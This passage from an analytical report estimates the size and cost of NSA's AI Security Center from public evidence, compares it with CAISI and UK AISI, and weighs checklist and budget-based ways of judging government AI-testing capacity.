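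Bounds on the AI center's staff are much wider. INSA's *Tahira Mammen*, a profile from an association of intelligence agencies and contractors, names the center's acting chief since December 2023, so the lower bound is one person. The upper bound is NSA's whole workforce, which outsiders estimate at 30,000 to 40,000. These bounds rule out numbers outside them but give no reason to prefer any number between them. The midpoint, for example, is about 20,000, which would absurdly imply that half of NSA works on AI security.

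### Correcting for the people nobody sees

If an analyst knows what fraction of a group appears in public sources, it is easy to estimate the size of the whole group:

estimated staff = observed staff ÷ detection rate

Five observed staff imply a total of 10 if the detection rate is 50% and 100 if it is 5%. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the assumed rate.

Chance adds more uncertainty even when the rate is known. At a rate of 50%, a center with 5 to 19 people could plausibly produce five sightings. At 5%, the plausible range is roughly 30 to 230 people.

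An analyst can measure what share of staff a search finds at an organization of known size, then apply that rate elsewhere. If a search of professional profiles finds 12 of the 30 people at a civilian institute, the detection rate is 40%. At that rate, finding five people at NSA would imply a staff of about 13. NSA's real rate is almost certainly lower, so 13 is probably too low. The comparison therefore helps set the bottom of the range but not the top.

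### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works with two lists of people:

estimated total = people on list A × people on list B ÷ people on both

Suppose one list has 20 names, another has 15, and five names appear on both. A third of the people on list B are also on list A. If list A also includes a third of everyone else, its 20 names imply a total of 60:

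20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

The two lists contain 30 different people, so the method implies that another 30 are on neither. It doesn't need an outside estimate of the detection rate, as a simple detection correction does, because the rate can be estimated from the overlap between the lists.

The formula works only if being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. Public lists of intelligence staff usually don't meet this condition. The center's chief appears in both INSA's profile and FedScoop's *Tahira Mammen* because leading the center includes representing it in public. If each profile counts as a list of one, the formula gives 1 × 1 ÷ 1 = 1, which would mean the chief has no staff.

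Larger lists can have the same weakness. The people who speak at conferences are likely to be the people who write public guidance, so the two lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too small. If the overlap in the example were 10 instead of five, the total would fall from 60 to 30. Lists can also overlap too little. A list of new recruits and a list of retired staff might share no names, and the formula would then divide by zero.

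The method also undercounts if some people can't appear on either list. If the center had another 100 employees who never speak in public, publish or keep a profile, the two lists would be unchanged and the estimate would still be 60, although the true total would be 160.

The formula also assumes that nobody joins or leaves between the two lists, but NSA is reorganizing, so a list from summer 2026 and one from December could describe different units. Publishing the lists could put the people on them at risk, and an analyst only needs to report the counts.

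### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian estimate starts with how likely each possible answer seems before looking at the evidence. The analyst multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that answer were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

updated probability ∝ starting probability × chance of the evidence

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose an analyst thinks the NSA center has 20, 60 or 200 staff, considers all three numbers equally likely, and then finds five staff members in public sources. The table shows the updated probabilities for two detection rates.

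| Possible staff | Before the search | After, if the rate is 10% | After, if the rate is 2.5% | After, if either rate is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 16% | Under 1% | 8% |
| 60 | 33% | 84% | 7% | 46% |
| 200 | 33% | Under 1% | 93% | 46% |

From the same evidence, and without arithmetic errors, an analyst who assumes a rate of 10% would be fairly confident that the center has 60 people, while one who assumes 2.5% would be even more confident that it has 200. An analyst who admits not knowing which rate is right can conclude that 20 is unlikely but can't tell whether 60 or 200 is closer.

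The method is still useful because it can combine several kinds of evidence and requires the analyst to state assumptions that others can dispute. But a second signal helps much less when it shares the first one's weakness. If NSA tells staff to stay out of public view, that may reduce the number of profiles, conference talks and signed papers. An analyst who treated the three as independent evidence would become more confident with each one that the center is small.

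### A worked example for the NSA center

The ranges in this example are illustrative because NSA has published none of the numbers needed to replace them. The example estimates the center's staff from public names, from its parent's budget and from its publications, then converts between people and money using IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee.

| Starting point | Assumption | Staff | Annual cost |
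|---|---|---|---|
| Five people found in public sources (invented) | Public sources show 5% to 50% of staff | 10–100 | $3.5 million–$35 million |
| A parent budget of $15 billion | The center gets 0.01% to 1% | 4–430 | $1.5 million–$150 million |
| Four to eight published guidance sheets | Staff spend 1% to 25% of their time on them | 3–160 | $1.1 million–$56 million |

Hiring notices could replace the names in the first row but would not narrow the estimate. If the notices led to five to 15 hires a year, and each person stayed two to seven years, the center would have 10 to 105 staff.

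The $15 billion in the second row is the rough estimate of NSA's share of national intelligence spending. Military cyber spending could also be used as the parent budget. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* puts the request for that spending at about $15.1 billion. The two totals cover different things, but they happen to be close, so choosing between them barely affects the result. The assumed share matters far more, because moving it from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the result by 100.

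Public sources don't establish that share. CAISI's $10 million budget is 0.54% of NIST's $1.85 billion, and the same share of $15 billion would be $81 million, enough for about 230 people. But CAISI's share is that high partly because NIST is small. If CAISI moved to NSA with the same staff and budget, it would receive only 0.07% of NSA's budget.

The third row starts from the earlier estimate that NSA's eight AI sheets needed about 1.6 full-time staff. The four clearly credited to the center would need half as many, or 0.8. Dividing by the share of time that staff spend writing for the public gives the total:

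0.8 ÷ 25% = about 3, and 1.6 ÷ 1% = 160

The low figure is plausible if the center mainly exists to publish advice, but even 160 could be too low if it mainly does classified work.

All three ranges include 10 to 100, but that overlap is not a reliable combined estimate. It is the range in the first row, which is the narrowest because the example assumes that public sources show at least 5% of staff. If they showed only 1%, five names would imply 500 people, which is above the upper limit of either of the other methods.

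The midpoints of the ranges make the three methods seem to agree even more closely, but this mostly reflects assumptions that seemed reasonable to someone who already had CAISI's size in mind. The geometric means, the usual midpoints for ranges this wide, are 32, 43 and 23 people, close to the 23 to 36 that CAISI could afford on $15 million. An analyst who expected 300 people could choose assumptions that would support 300 equally well.

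The costs are less certain than the staff numbers because the $350,000 figure covers pay and ordinary running costs, but not outside contracts or large amounts of computing. A 10-person center that makes heavy use of the agencies' secret chips could cost more than a 100-person center that only writes guidance.

### Secrecy hides the most sensitive work

Correcting a count for undetected staff works best when they resemble the staff who were detected. At an intelligence agency they usually don't, because officials decide what to hide based on the type of work. NSA lists three aims for its AI Security Center: detecting and countering weaknesses in AI systems, working with industry and experts, and developing and promoting good security practices. Partnerships and published advice have to be at least partly public, but finding a weakness before an adversary does may leave no public trace.

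Suppose the center has 20 people who write guidance and 80 who do classified testing. If public sources identify half of the writers and 2.5% of the testers, an outsider will find 10 writers and two testers. An analyst who somehow knew that the overall detection rate was 12% would correctly estimate 100 staff. The analyst would still be badly wrong about what the center does, because writers make up 83% of the people found but only 20% of the staff.

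The same effect makes civilian work look larger relative to the whole. If a country had 100 civilian testers and 100 classified ones, and public sources showed 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, the civilian group would appear nine times as large as the classified one. If 10 testers then moved from civilian to classified work, the visible total would fall from 100 to 92, although the country would still have 200 testers. The June 2026 order that put classified testing under NSA's direction may have caused such a shift.

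Document counts have the same problem. In a joint statement with CISA and the national cyber director's office, NSA told the public about recent advances in "cryptographic and cybersecurity capabilities". The statement counts as one document in a tally of NSA's output, however much classified analysis went into it.

However, secrecy is not evidence that the hidden effort is large. A classified program can be understaffed, and secrecy makes the shortage harder to notice. Outsiders know about the empty posts at the Pentagon's office for responsible AI because that office is public, but a similar shortage at the NSA might go unreported for years.

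### Counting every defense AI dollar as safety

Counting all defense AI spending as safety capacity to make up for hidden work would overstate capacity by far more than omitting that work understates it. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) lists the $54.6 billion request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group as a single research line, although most of the money is for hardware and supplies. At $350,000 each, the request would pay for 156,000 AI safety employees, about four times the highest common estimate of NSA's entire workforce.

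Smaller programs with "AI" in their descriptions can mislead in the same way. The Department of War lists $1.47 billion for Alpha-1, the line that includes its AI "pace setting" projects. About $970 million of that is in the regular budget, and $500 million depends on reconciliation. Counting the whole line as safety spending would add 98 times CAISI's budget to the American total, even though the projects are mainly meant to put AI to use.

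The rule that Fravel and colleagues apply to military budgets, that "like should be compared to like", would prevent many of these errors. If an analyst includes NSA's guidance writers in the American total, the British total should include the people who write AI guidance at the National Cyber Security Centre. If the analyst counts a share of the spy agencies' chips, UK AISI's access to public supercomputers should count too. The rule can't reveal hidden staff, but it keeps analysts from mistaking a change in definition for a difference between countries.

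### Checking tasks instead of adding up money

Another approach is to ask whether a body can do what AI testing requires. It must obtain a model before release, run it on suitable hardware, test it competently and act on the result. The table applies these requirements to the three main bodies, using what was public in early December 2026.

| Task | CAISI | UK AISI | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a model before release | Yes, in 2024 | Yes, in 2024 | Unconfirmed |
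| Run it on suitable hardware | Yes for some models; secure hardware unknown | Yes; priority access to public supercomputers | Probably, but capacity for testing unknown |
| Test it | Yes, with published results | Yes, with published results and software | Has the assignment; no published results |
| Act on the result | Can inform developers and officials | Can inform developers and officials | Director decides which models are "covered" |

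A government body can have money and an obvious need for a model but still lack access to it. CISA helps defend the country's critical infrastructure, but according to IFP, it still didn't have access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, weeks after its release. A larger budget would not have helped until someone gave CISA the model.

NSA's position is less clear. *Tim Kosiba* (Bennet, 2026) reports that in August the agency's deputy director did not confirm that any developer had given it a model before public release.

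How NSA accesses a model matters as much as whether it has access. Bennet lists several possibilities. NSA could use a model through a company's own service, which needs little government hardware but might let the company see the test questions. It could run the model on government-controlled computers, which would keep the questions secret but require enough suitable chips. It could also use the model to look for weaknesses in classified networks, which would make the networks safer but wouldn't require NSA to measure how dangerous the model itself is.

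A "yes" for testing can also cover very different standards of work. IFP explains that evaluators need to try different ways of setting up a model to find out what it can do. They may also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to learn whether it failed because a question was faulty. A team that runs a standard test once and records the score would get the same "yes" on the checklist.

The checklist's main weakness is that it ignores scale. A body that tests one model a year gets the same marks as one that tests 50. The June order allows at most 30 days of early access, so the number of models a center can test at once matters. Suppose a proper test takes six people the full 30 days. A center with 10 testers could handle one model at a time, while a center with 100 could handle 16. Even if NSA can do every task on the list, uncertainty about the size of its staff leaves it unclear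 how many models it could test at once.

Money estimates have the opposite weakness. They measure scale reasonably well but treat different resources as interchangeable. The tasks depend on one another, so a center with excellent staff can't test anything without access to a model, and if it lacks influence, nobody may act on the dangers it finds. IFP's task-by-task budget for CAISI partly combines the two approaches, but it still assumes that developers will provide their models and that officials will listen.

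The checklist suits secret organizations better than a staff estimate in one respect. One confirmed case is enough to show that a body can do a task, whereas a staff estimate needs a detection rate that outsiders don't have. If NSA and a developer announced that the agency had tested a model before release, the "unconfirmed" in the table would become a "yes", even if the center's budget stayed secret. Continued silence would not justify changing it to a "no".
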